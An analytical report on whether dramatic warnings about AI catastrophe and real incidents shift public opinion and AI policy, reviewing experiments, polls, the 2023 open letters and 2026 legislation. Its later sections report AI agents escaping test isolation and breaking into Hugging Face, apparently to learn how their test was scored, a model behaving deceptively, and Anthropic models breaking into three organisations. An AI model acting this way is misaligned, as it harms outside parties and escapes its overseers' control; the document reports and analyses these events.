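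The researchers included the packet mainly to check that one reading session could change opinions at all. They were primarily studying the effect of describing AI as though it were human, for example by writing that a system "thinks" or "makes decisions". Neutral articles had much the same effect with or without such language. This suggests that the content of a campaigner's warning matters more than whether its wording makes AI sound like a person.

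The loss of faith in safety testing could be a problem, because in Witte's model doubts about a remedy can make people defensive, and testing is one of the main remedies on offer. Readers might instead conclude that governments need to do something stronger than testing. Hou and colleagues did not ask about policies, so their results are compatible with either reaction.

### An evening at Harvard

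On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author, with Yudkowsky, of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke to about 180 people at a public event at Harvard. He summarised the book's case in 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people they could match across both polls.

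Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That change looks large largely because people chose from seven ranges, including 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer in order. If 44 people answer above 60% and the next person chooses 40–60%, the median is 50%. If that person moves up a range, it becomes 70%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Only a third of the audience gave a higher answer after the event, while 61% gave the same answer and 7% gave a lower one.

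Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who knew a little about it, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, nobody raised an estimate and two lowered theirs. Both groups started from similar estimates, so the difference is not because the experts were already too worried to go higher. Ten people are too few to show that experts in general find the arguments unpersuasive.

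The polls had no control group, and nearly everyone had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with an alarming title. About half of the audience either did not complete both polls or could not be matched between them. Although the polls were anonymous, some respondents may have given the answer that seemed polite after listening to the speaker for an hour.

People who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they were updating their beliefs in response to arguments. But people persuaded by a poor argument will also feel more confident. Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the study.

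Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. The statement put AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so people could agree with it without ranking the three.

### Choosing between messages

People did have to choose in a study by three organisations that want the public to demand rules for AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

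The survey used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the respondent chose the most and the least compelling. Each person answered 15 questions, seeing each message about 3.3 times on average. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times.

A simple way to score a message is

(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown.

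If people chose a message as best 1,400 times and as worst 700 times out of 3,500, it would score 0.2. A message they chose equally often as best and worst would score zero.

Unlike a rating scale, the method prevents people from calling everything important. But it can only compare the messages with one another. Each question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero however good or bad they are. Someone who would never sign a petition still has to choose a "best" message 15 times. The ranking could be the same whether every message doubled the number of people who signed or none had any effect.

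People were also predicting their own reactions, and the experiments on vividness suggest that they can do this badly. To find out whether a message causes action, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see different messages or none, then count how many in each group signed a real petition.

Overall, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. The paper's summary describes existential risk as the weakest theme across all demographics, but in its own breakdown the theme ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

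A theme's score can depend heavily on how its three messages are worded. One message about mental health, in which a chatbot therapist makes someone doubt what is real, pulled down that theme's score, which would otherwise have been about zero. Other messages about extinction might likewise do better than the three tested.

Jobs ranked first among the themes, but messages about them could still produce few letters to representatives. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

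### The argument for starting with nearer harms

Trippenbach and colleagues give several reasons why warnings of extinction work poorly. People avoid thoughts of death, according to terror management theory, though its best-known experiment has failed to replicate. They also underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, so forecasts of rapid progress in AI seem unrealistic. And they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they infer these explanations from research on other subjects and have no experiments on AI to support them.

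Nuclear war is an awkward case for the point about experience, because *The Day After* drew enormous attention to a kind of war nobody had lived through. The paper argues that in 1983 many millions still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, and that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This is plausible for Europe and Japan, but less convincing for the film's American audience, most of whom had never seen a bombed city in person.

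The proposed strategy is to campaign on harms that people already care about and use the public pressure to get rules that also guard against catastrophe. The paper's example is the public reaction to teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. In response, politicians could require companies to test systems before release, admit outside auditors and accept liability for harm. Each of these rules might also help with more dangerous systems. The environmental movement grew in a similar way, from separate campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy.

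Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign of this kind could lead only to age limits and parental controls. Their test compared messages, not the laws that might follow, so it provides no evidence on whether that would happen.

The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* is presented as joint work with the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State. All three have an interest in finding a message that mobilises people. They had no obvious reason to want existential risk to come last, because they say they are trying to reduce it. But an organisation that plans to campaign on jobs and children will welcome evidence for doing so. The paper's conclusions about mobilisation are also firmer than a ranking can support.

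### How both results can be true

Suppose a woman rates the danger that AI will destroy jobs at 8 out of 10 and the danger that it will destroy humanity at 5. After she reads some headlines about extinction, her second rating rises to 5.3. Hoes and Gilardi found a change of roughly this size, on a longer scale, in ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm. In an experiment like theirs, the rise would count as an effect. But if she then has to choose between a message about jobs and one about extinction, she will still choose the one about jobs. To reverse her choice, the headlines would have to raise her second rating about ten times as much.

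Which result matters more depends on what a campaign needs from the public. If a government has already drafted a safety law, it may be enough for voters to believe the danger is real and not object to the law. If no law has been drafted, campaigners have to make AI a higher priority than other problems, and a small increase in concern probably won't achieve that.

People may also support rules for AI without being especially afraid of it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey data, found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought existing rules went far enough, and that awareness of AI did not translate directly into support. The data can't show what caused what, but they suggest that pointing out gaps in the law may be as useful as stressing the size of the danger.

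### Evidence from later in 2026

The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and the 18 messages in the MaxDiff test all came before the incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups, held shortly before and after the full story came out, in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages about AI.

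In late July the script argued that people should fear a catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the consultancy instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the threat had seemed like conjecture in July but now seemed real.

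The comparison is suggestive, but Engagious gives no figures and did not assign people to the two scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, including adding an admission to the August version that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film. That may have made some listeners less sceptical. People responded by naming *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films.

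In the July groups, people supported six specific measures, including government testing of AI systems and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. If that holds more widely, people may not need to be frightened to approve of such measures, though frightening them might still affect how much they care whether the measures pass.

Personal stories may be another way to make a danger feel real. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues had people write a story about their own lives with an AI system, which suggested what might happen next based on details they had supplied. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding that delayed a medical appointment. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Neither dealt with an AI catastrophe, but a satellite attack is similar in that few people have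 lived through one.

Writing a story made both dangers feel closer than reading an expert's account did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The effect on policy attitudes was much smaller for science funding (0.16) than for satellites (0.54). When the comparison was with people who used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity, the effect on attitudes was 0.67 for satellites and 0.10 for science funding, and the latter was not statistically significant.

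So the same increase in closeness can accompany a large change in what people support or hardly any. Ashkinaze and colleagues expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject divides people less. They also used seven sliders to measure attitudes on satellites, compared with two items on science funding, so some of the gap may come from better measurement. As at Harvard, people who knew little about the subject tended to respond most. For science funding, those who knew more hardly changed their policy attitudes.

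Neither experiment recorded what people did. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) came closer, in a climate change study with 1,654 participants. Parents read either a factual report on the climate or a letter from the future, written as if by their child or by a stranger. The letters did not make parents more supportive of climate policy than the report did, or more willing to give a bonus payment to a charity that plants trees. Letters from the imagined child did no better than letters from a stranger. A vivid, personal message can therefore fail to improve on plain facts, though the letters and the report may both have persuaded people.

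### What nobody has tested

Campaigners can buy attention more easily than they can change what people think or do. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the danger of extinction from AI, had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One video that it paid another channel to make had 1.6 million, and an episode of *SciShow* that it sponsored had 1.8 million. These figures measure how many times people started the videos, not whether they thought about AI afterwards.

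The evidence on concern is better, but it covers only the first few minutes after a warning. Hoes and Gilardi excluded people who had taken part in one experiment from the next, so they questioned nobody twice. At Harvard, the researchers collected no personal details, so they could not have contacted the audience again. No study of warnings about AI catastrophe seems to have questioned people again weeks later. The effect of *An Inconvenient Truth* on carbon offsets faded within months, and the effect of a few headlines may well fade faster.

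Studies have barely tested whether warnings make AI a higher priority relative to other problems. The Harvard audience could call AI a global priority without weighing it against anything else, and the MaxDiff test ranked messages about AI against one another, not AI against housing or health care. Researchers could ask the "most important problem" question after a warning. Even a small rise in the share of people naming AI would be informative, because so few name it now.

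There appears to be no published result on whether these warnings lead people to write to a politician, give money or vote differently. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they do not report in their article how many signed in each group. Their data are public, so another researcher could look for the answer without running a new experiment.

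## Have dramatic warnings or real incidents moved AI policy?

No experiment has measured whether warnings about AI lead people to press their governments, but recent history offers some evidence. Since 2023, people worried about AI have issued open letters, a detailed scenario and a bestselling book about catastrophe. AI has also been linked to real harms, including suicides and a large cyberattack. We can judge each of these by whether attention rose, whether AI became a higher priority, and whether a company or government then made a decision it was not already going to make.

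Policy decisions are the hardest effect to attribute to a warning or incident, because a law that passes a month after a disaster may have been in draft for a year. Timing alone can't prove influence, though it can rule it out if the decision came first. The evidence is stronger if the decision addresses the specific thing that went wrong.

### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from technology, published a letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton, Altman and Amodei signed it.

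Trippenbach and colleagues used Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025 to check whether the two letters affected attention. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement came out, but from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero for more than two years after both letters.

Searches for a phrase can multiply while its line on the chart stays near zero, because Google does not publish the number of searches. It sets the busiest point on a chart to 100 and scales everything else to match. Suppose that "AI suicide" had 100,000 searches in its busiest week, and that the extinction statement raised weekly searches for "AI regulation" from 400 to 2,000. On a chart of both phrases, "AI regulation" would rise from 0.4 to 2, which looks flat even though searches increased fivefold. The charts are therefore better for comparing topics than for showing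 whether interest in a small one grew. Trippenbach and colleagues call the search data illustrative, and think donations to campaign groups or membership figures would be a better guide.

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. But ChatGPT came out just before the first survey, and tens of millions of people tried it before the second, so the letters may have had little to do with the change. In 2025 the figure was still about 50%.

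However, AI did not become a high priority for the public. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in various polls, about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

Several decisions followed the letters. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, the British government announced an international summit on AI safety, which it held at Bletchley Park in November. In July seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and in October President Biden signed his executive order on AI. But Britain had already announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April, and the White House had met with the heads of AI companies in early May. The European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act, the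 main binding law of the period, in 2021.

One fairly clear sign that the pause letter reached lawmakers came in April 2023, when a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act replied with a letter of their own. They shared some of its concerns and called for a summit on very powerful AI. The letters probably helped put extinction on the agenda of meetings that governments were starting to hold anyway, but no leading company stopped training for the six months the pause letter had asked for.

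### A scenario and a book

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI systems might come to do AI research themselves. In one of its two endings, the systems kill nearly everyone. The press covered the scenario, but Trippenbach and colleagues identify no peak in "AI extinction" searches that spring. Charts of that search term would have missed anyone who searched for the title instead.

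In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Two months later, the administration published an AI plan that mostly aimed to speed up development. As with the story of Biden and *Mission: Impossible*, we can infer little from the fact that someone in power has seen a warning. Vance may have taken the danger seriously and still thought that falling behind China was worse.

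Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, and it became a bestseller. The search data end that month, so they provide almost no evidence about its effect. On 29 September California's governor signed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislature had passed the bill three days before the book came out, so the book's publication can't explain that vote.

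The book's main demand was an international ban on building superhuman AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, lists bans on superintelligence among the proposals that had support from both American parties by November 2026. The book may have helped to make the idea respectable. But much else happened in the fourteen months between the book and the guide, including the attack on Hugging Face, and no such ban has passed.

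### Teenage suicides linked to chatbots

Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more than searches for "AI extinction" ever had. Trippenbach and colleagues match the three peaks to news coverage in April 2023 of a man's death in Belgium, in October 2024 of a 14-year-old's in Florida, and in August 2025 of a 16-year-old's in California. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose during the last peak. The researchers conclude that a harm people can imagine in their own family leads them to think about rules in a way that extinction does not.

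The timing only partly supports this. News of the first two deaths also led people to search for "AI suicide", but searches for "AI regulation" didn't visibly rise. Perhaps those stories were too small to prompt such searches. Or people may have searched for "AI regulation" in late August and September 2025 partly because California's legislature was finishing several AI bills. The charts also can't show whether the same people searched for both phrases.

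Decisions came quickly after the Californian boy's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Within a week, the company promised parental controls. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. In October California's governor signed a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours that they are not talking to a person.

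A state senator introduced that bill in January 2025, so the August lawsuit cannot have prompted it. But the bill came three months after the Florida boy's mother sued a chatbot company, and she campaigned for it. This is the strongest case so far of a harm leading to a binding rule on AI, because the law addresses exactly what went wrong and its supporters cited the deaths as their reason.

It also addressed little beyond those deaths. The companion law does not require the safety tests or independent audits that Trippenbach and colleagues hoped public anger would bring. The governor vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed it, and that bill would have kept children from using many such chatbots.

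### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. According to *Brief independent investigation* (2026) by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

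The attack fits Birkland's idea of a focusing event because it was sudden and did limited harm but showed that much worse was possible. It was also a near miss, which people can read as proof either that the danger is real or that companies can contain it.

Most people in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of the attack, so public attention was limited at first. Attention lasted longer among journalists and politicians. More than four months later, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still opened with AI models that had "gone rogue" in unauthorised cyberattacks, and reported that warnings were growing louder.

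### The most important problem

Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list. The closest category to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". This table compares it with two other issues, using Gallup's *Most Important Problem* and the July 2026 results. An asterisk means less than 0.5%.

| Month in 2026 | Computers and technology (%) | War in the Middle East (%) | Immigration (%) |
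|---|---|---|---|
| January | * | 1 | 10 |
| February | * | * | 20 |
| March | * | 5 | 14 |
| April | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| May | * | 5 | 8 |
| June | * | 4 | 9 |
| July | * | 3 | 12 |
| August | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| September | 1 | 7 | 10 |

Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults for the July figures between 1 and 19 July, finishing the day before OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. The August and September figures, collected afterwards, are both 1%. They are weak evidence of an increase, because 0.5% of 1,200 people is only six, and one more person mentioning computers can change the published figure from an asterisk (less than 0.5%) to 1%. The figure was also 1% in April, three months before the attack.

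Gallup gives a margin of error of 4 points, which applies to answers that about half of people give. For an answer near 1%, the equivalent margin is about

4 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 0.25) ≈ 0.8 points.

The poll could therefore easily have missed a small rise, but it would almost certainly have detected one to 3%. The other columns show larger changes. The share who named immigration doubled in a month and was back near its old level by April, and the share who named the war rose from almost nothing to 8% in two months.

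Some concern about AI may be counted under other categories. Gallup might put the answer "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment. But mentions of unemployment did not rise after the attack either, going from 2% in August to 1% in September. The September interviews began on September 1, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the warnings and pauses that filled the news in the second half of the month.

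AI also ranked far below the economy and living costs in a poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago (AP-NORC) before the November elections, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

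### Polls in which AI ranks high

Other polls seem to show more concern about AI. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration. But people in that survey could have several top concerns, while Gallup asks about problems today and most people give only one or two answers.

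Chapman University's yearly survey of Americans' fears put AI in its top ten for the first time in 2026. Nearly 52% feared that AI would harm the political process, which placed it third, and almost 50% feared that it would hurt the economy. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes AI as "climbing the ranks", but the survey can't show a rise because, as Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* points out, it had never asked about AI before. Chapman also collected the answers in the spring, before the attack.

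Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* offers some better evidence that concern has grown. It reports that more Americans than in past years think AI does more harm than good, and that fewer trust businesses to use it responsibly. This is compatible with the monthly tables because they measure priority rather than concern.

In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, treat the poll as something close to a mandate for AI policy. But the question named AI for voters, grouped it with data centres and did not make them weigh it against other issues. Many people dislike data centres because they use a lot of electricity and water. In another poll cited by EconoTimes, 72% opposed having an AI data centre in their community. The 56% could therefore include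 many voters who were worried about their electricity bills and had never heard of Hugging Face.

Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. This was the public's most direct effect on AI policy in 2026, and it concerned a local nuisance. The measures might slow AI development slightly by making data centres harder to build, but they don't make companies test their AI systems or keep control of them.

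### Decisions before and after the attack

The table lists the main American decisions on AI safety between April and September 2026. Several came too early for the attack to have caused them.

| Date | Decision | Legal force | Link to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| By April | New York settles the final form of its law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | None, because it came first |
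| 6 July | Illinois's governor signs an AI law | Binding | None, because it came five days before |
| Before 20 July | The FTC starts an inquiry into AI companies | Official investigation | Reportedly began before OpenAI's disclosure |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training | Company's own choice | Likely, though a powerful new model also worried the company |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports pausing some training and outside cyber tests | Company's own choice | Possible, but its own models had broken into three organisations |
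| By 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Congressional investigation | Direct, since the break-in is its subject |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* and promises to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic | Pledge | Possible |
| 25 September | The United States announces an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents | Diplomatic commitment | Possible |
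| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Company's own choice | Mainly later incidents |
| 29 September | President Trump and six technology companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary | Possible |

Government actions can look like responses to an incident because of their timing, even when they began earlier. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI's disclosure, although an official confirmed it on 30 September, ten weeks after the disclosure. If so, the attack may have changed what the FTC's investigators asked, but it did not prompt the inquiry. Similarly, a review of AI laws passed in the summer of the attack would include the Illinois law, although the governor signed it before the attack.

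Of the changes that followed the attack, the pause that OpenAI announced in August is the one the attack most likely caused. OpenAI stopped some of its training a few weeks after its own agents had caused the harm, and said that it would rewrite its safety rules. But it also had another reason to pause, because on 7 August it had said that it could not rule out that a new model had reached its highest category of danger for cyberattacks. Anthropic's pause is harder to attribute to the attack, because in late July Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its own models.

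The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, but no leading company stopped. In 2026, companies did pause parts of their work, though for less than six months. A company whose own systems have attacked someone has reasons to stop beyond those in a letter, because it may face lawsuits and its engineers know that a particular safeguard has failed.

Amodei's essay is itself a dramatic warning, so it could be a cause as well as an effect. He proposed outside evaluators in every leading company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman agreed within days to match the promise on evaluators. But the essay appeared two months after the attack and after several other incidents, which may be why it was better received than the letters of 2023. We can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the events that made it believable.

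The dialogue with China came out of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that also dealt with trade and military matters. The incident channel closely fits the events of the summer, since governments would want a way to tell each other about an attack by AI agents that nobody had ordered. The two sides described the rest differently, with the American announcement calling it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's statement calling it an AI dialogue. Such talks might lead to common rules, but the announcement doesn't limit either country's AI development.

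### Pledges and binding rules

Nearly all the measures in the table that could be responses to the attack are investigations or promises, and almost all the binding ones predate the attack. OpenAI could end its August pause whenever it liked, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Voluntary action can still reduce the risk, and it can start within days, while a law takes months or years. But a company that pauses alone may lose customers to competitors that don't, so the longer it pauses, the more reason it has to restart.

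The White House accord reflects this difference. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump. AP describes it as voluntary and says it relies largely on measures such as internal and external auditors, though it leaves room for regulation later. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". Three days before signing it, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day he signed, he promised never to "stifle" AI.

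A voluntary accord can be a step towards a law, because it gets companies used to auditors whom a law could later require. It can also take the place of a law, because a president who has signed it can say that he has dealt with the problem. There is some sign that the administration is following through. The White House has a new "SI Force" to oversee superintelligence, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it gave the leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also suggest that the administration in effect already approves advanced models before companies release them. If so, officials have more control than the accord's wording implies, but a later administration could give up that control without asking Congress.

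Congress took no binding action before the elections. On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. A day later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) said that the chance to act before the elections was essentially gone, though a few senators were still trying. By then, eight weeks had passed since OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. Congress took seventeen months to pass a law after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, so eight weeks without a law is weak evidence that the attack had no effect.

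### What happened after the elections

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and by early December members had proposed three substantial bills on advanced AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that would have advanced models evaluated and could block dangerous ones.

- The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model.
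- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to check models, and would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models, even before the companies use them internally. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow.

None of these bills has passed. Their contents are better evidence of influence than their dates are. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when unintended actions by their models harm outsiders, which closely matches what happened to Hugging Face. Lau and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits when AI systems help to build new ones. They also describe a new bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members that plans to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions or someone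 compromises it. Lawmakers probably would not have formed this group if there had been no AI incidents.

The attack is less likely to explain why there are bills at all. An earlier version of FRONTIER already existed, and Crowell & Moring date one Republican's proposal on advanced AI to June, a month before the attack. In Kingdon's terms, specialists had proposals ready and the incidents made the problem more pressing, but the election also changed the politics. The Democrats would probably have brought stricter bills even without the incidents, so they don't fully explain the change.

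Supporters would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto of any of these bills. That means 290 votes in the House of Representatives and 67 in the Senate if every seat is filled and everyone votes. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The bills have only one Republican sponsor so far, on the SAFE AI Act. The Democrats could also try to persuade the president to sign, perhaps by offering him something he wants in return.

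Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of it would not take effect for 18 months, although the government could order emergency halts almost at once. If it passed in June 2027, companies would not have to meet most of its requirements until December 2028. States may move faster. The elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments, and many of the winners had promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance.

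A different scandal led to binding rules within weeks. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was working for China. Her former company was a large buyer of Nvidia's AI chips, and officials had already been investigating whether it smuggled them. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad, and a week later it put trade restrictions on her former company. House leaders of both parties backed adding more chip controls to the annual defence bill.

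The Commerce Department could act quickly because it already had the legal power to control exports, and members of Congress had chip bills ready to attach. The story also involved a familiar danger, a foreign rival and a suspected spy, which politicians in both parties knew how to talk about. None of this was true of an attack by AI agents with no human enemy behind it. No federal regulator had the power to stop a company from training such agents, and Congress had not agreed on what such a regulator should do.

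The Nvidia affair may have helped AI safety as well as competing with it for time. AP reports that Huang's testimony in early December added to the sense of urgency, and Senator Elizabeth Warren used it to argue that technology executives can't police themselves. Her argument counts against the approach in the White House accord, which Huang had signed. But a hearing about spies and chip sales can fill the news without making anyone consider whether companies can control their AI systems.
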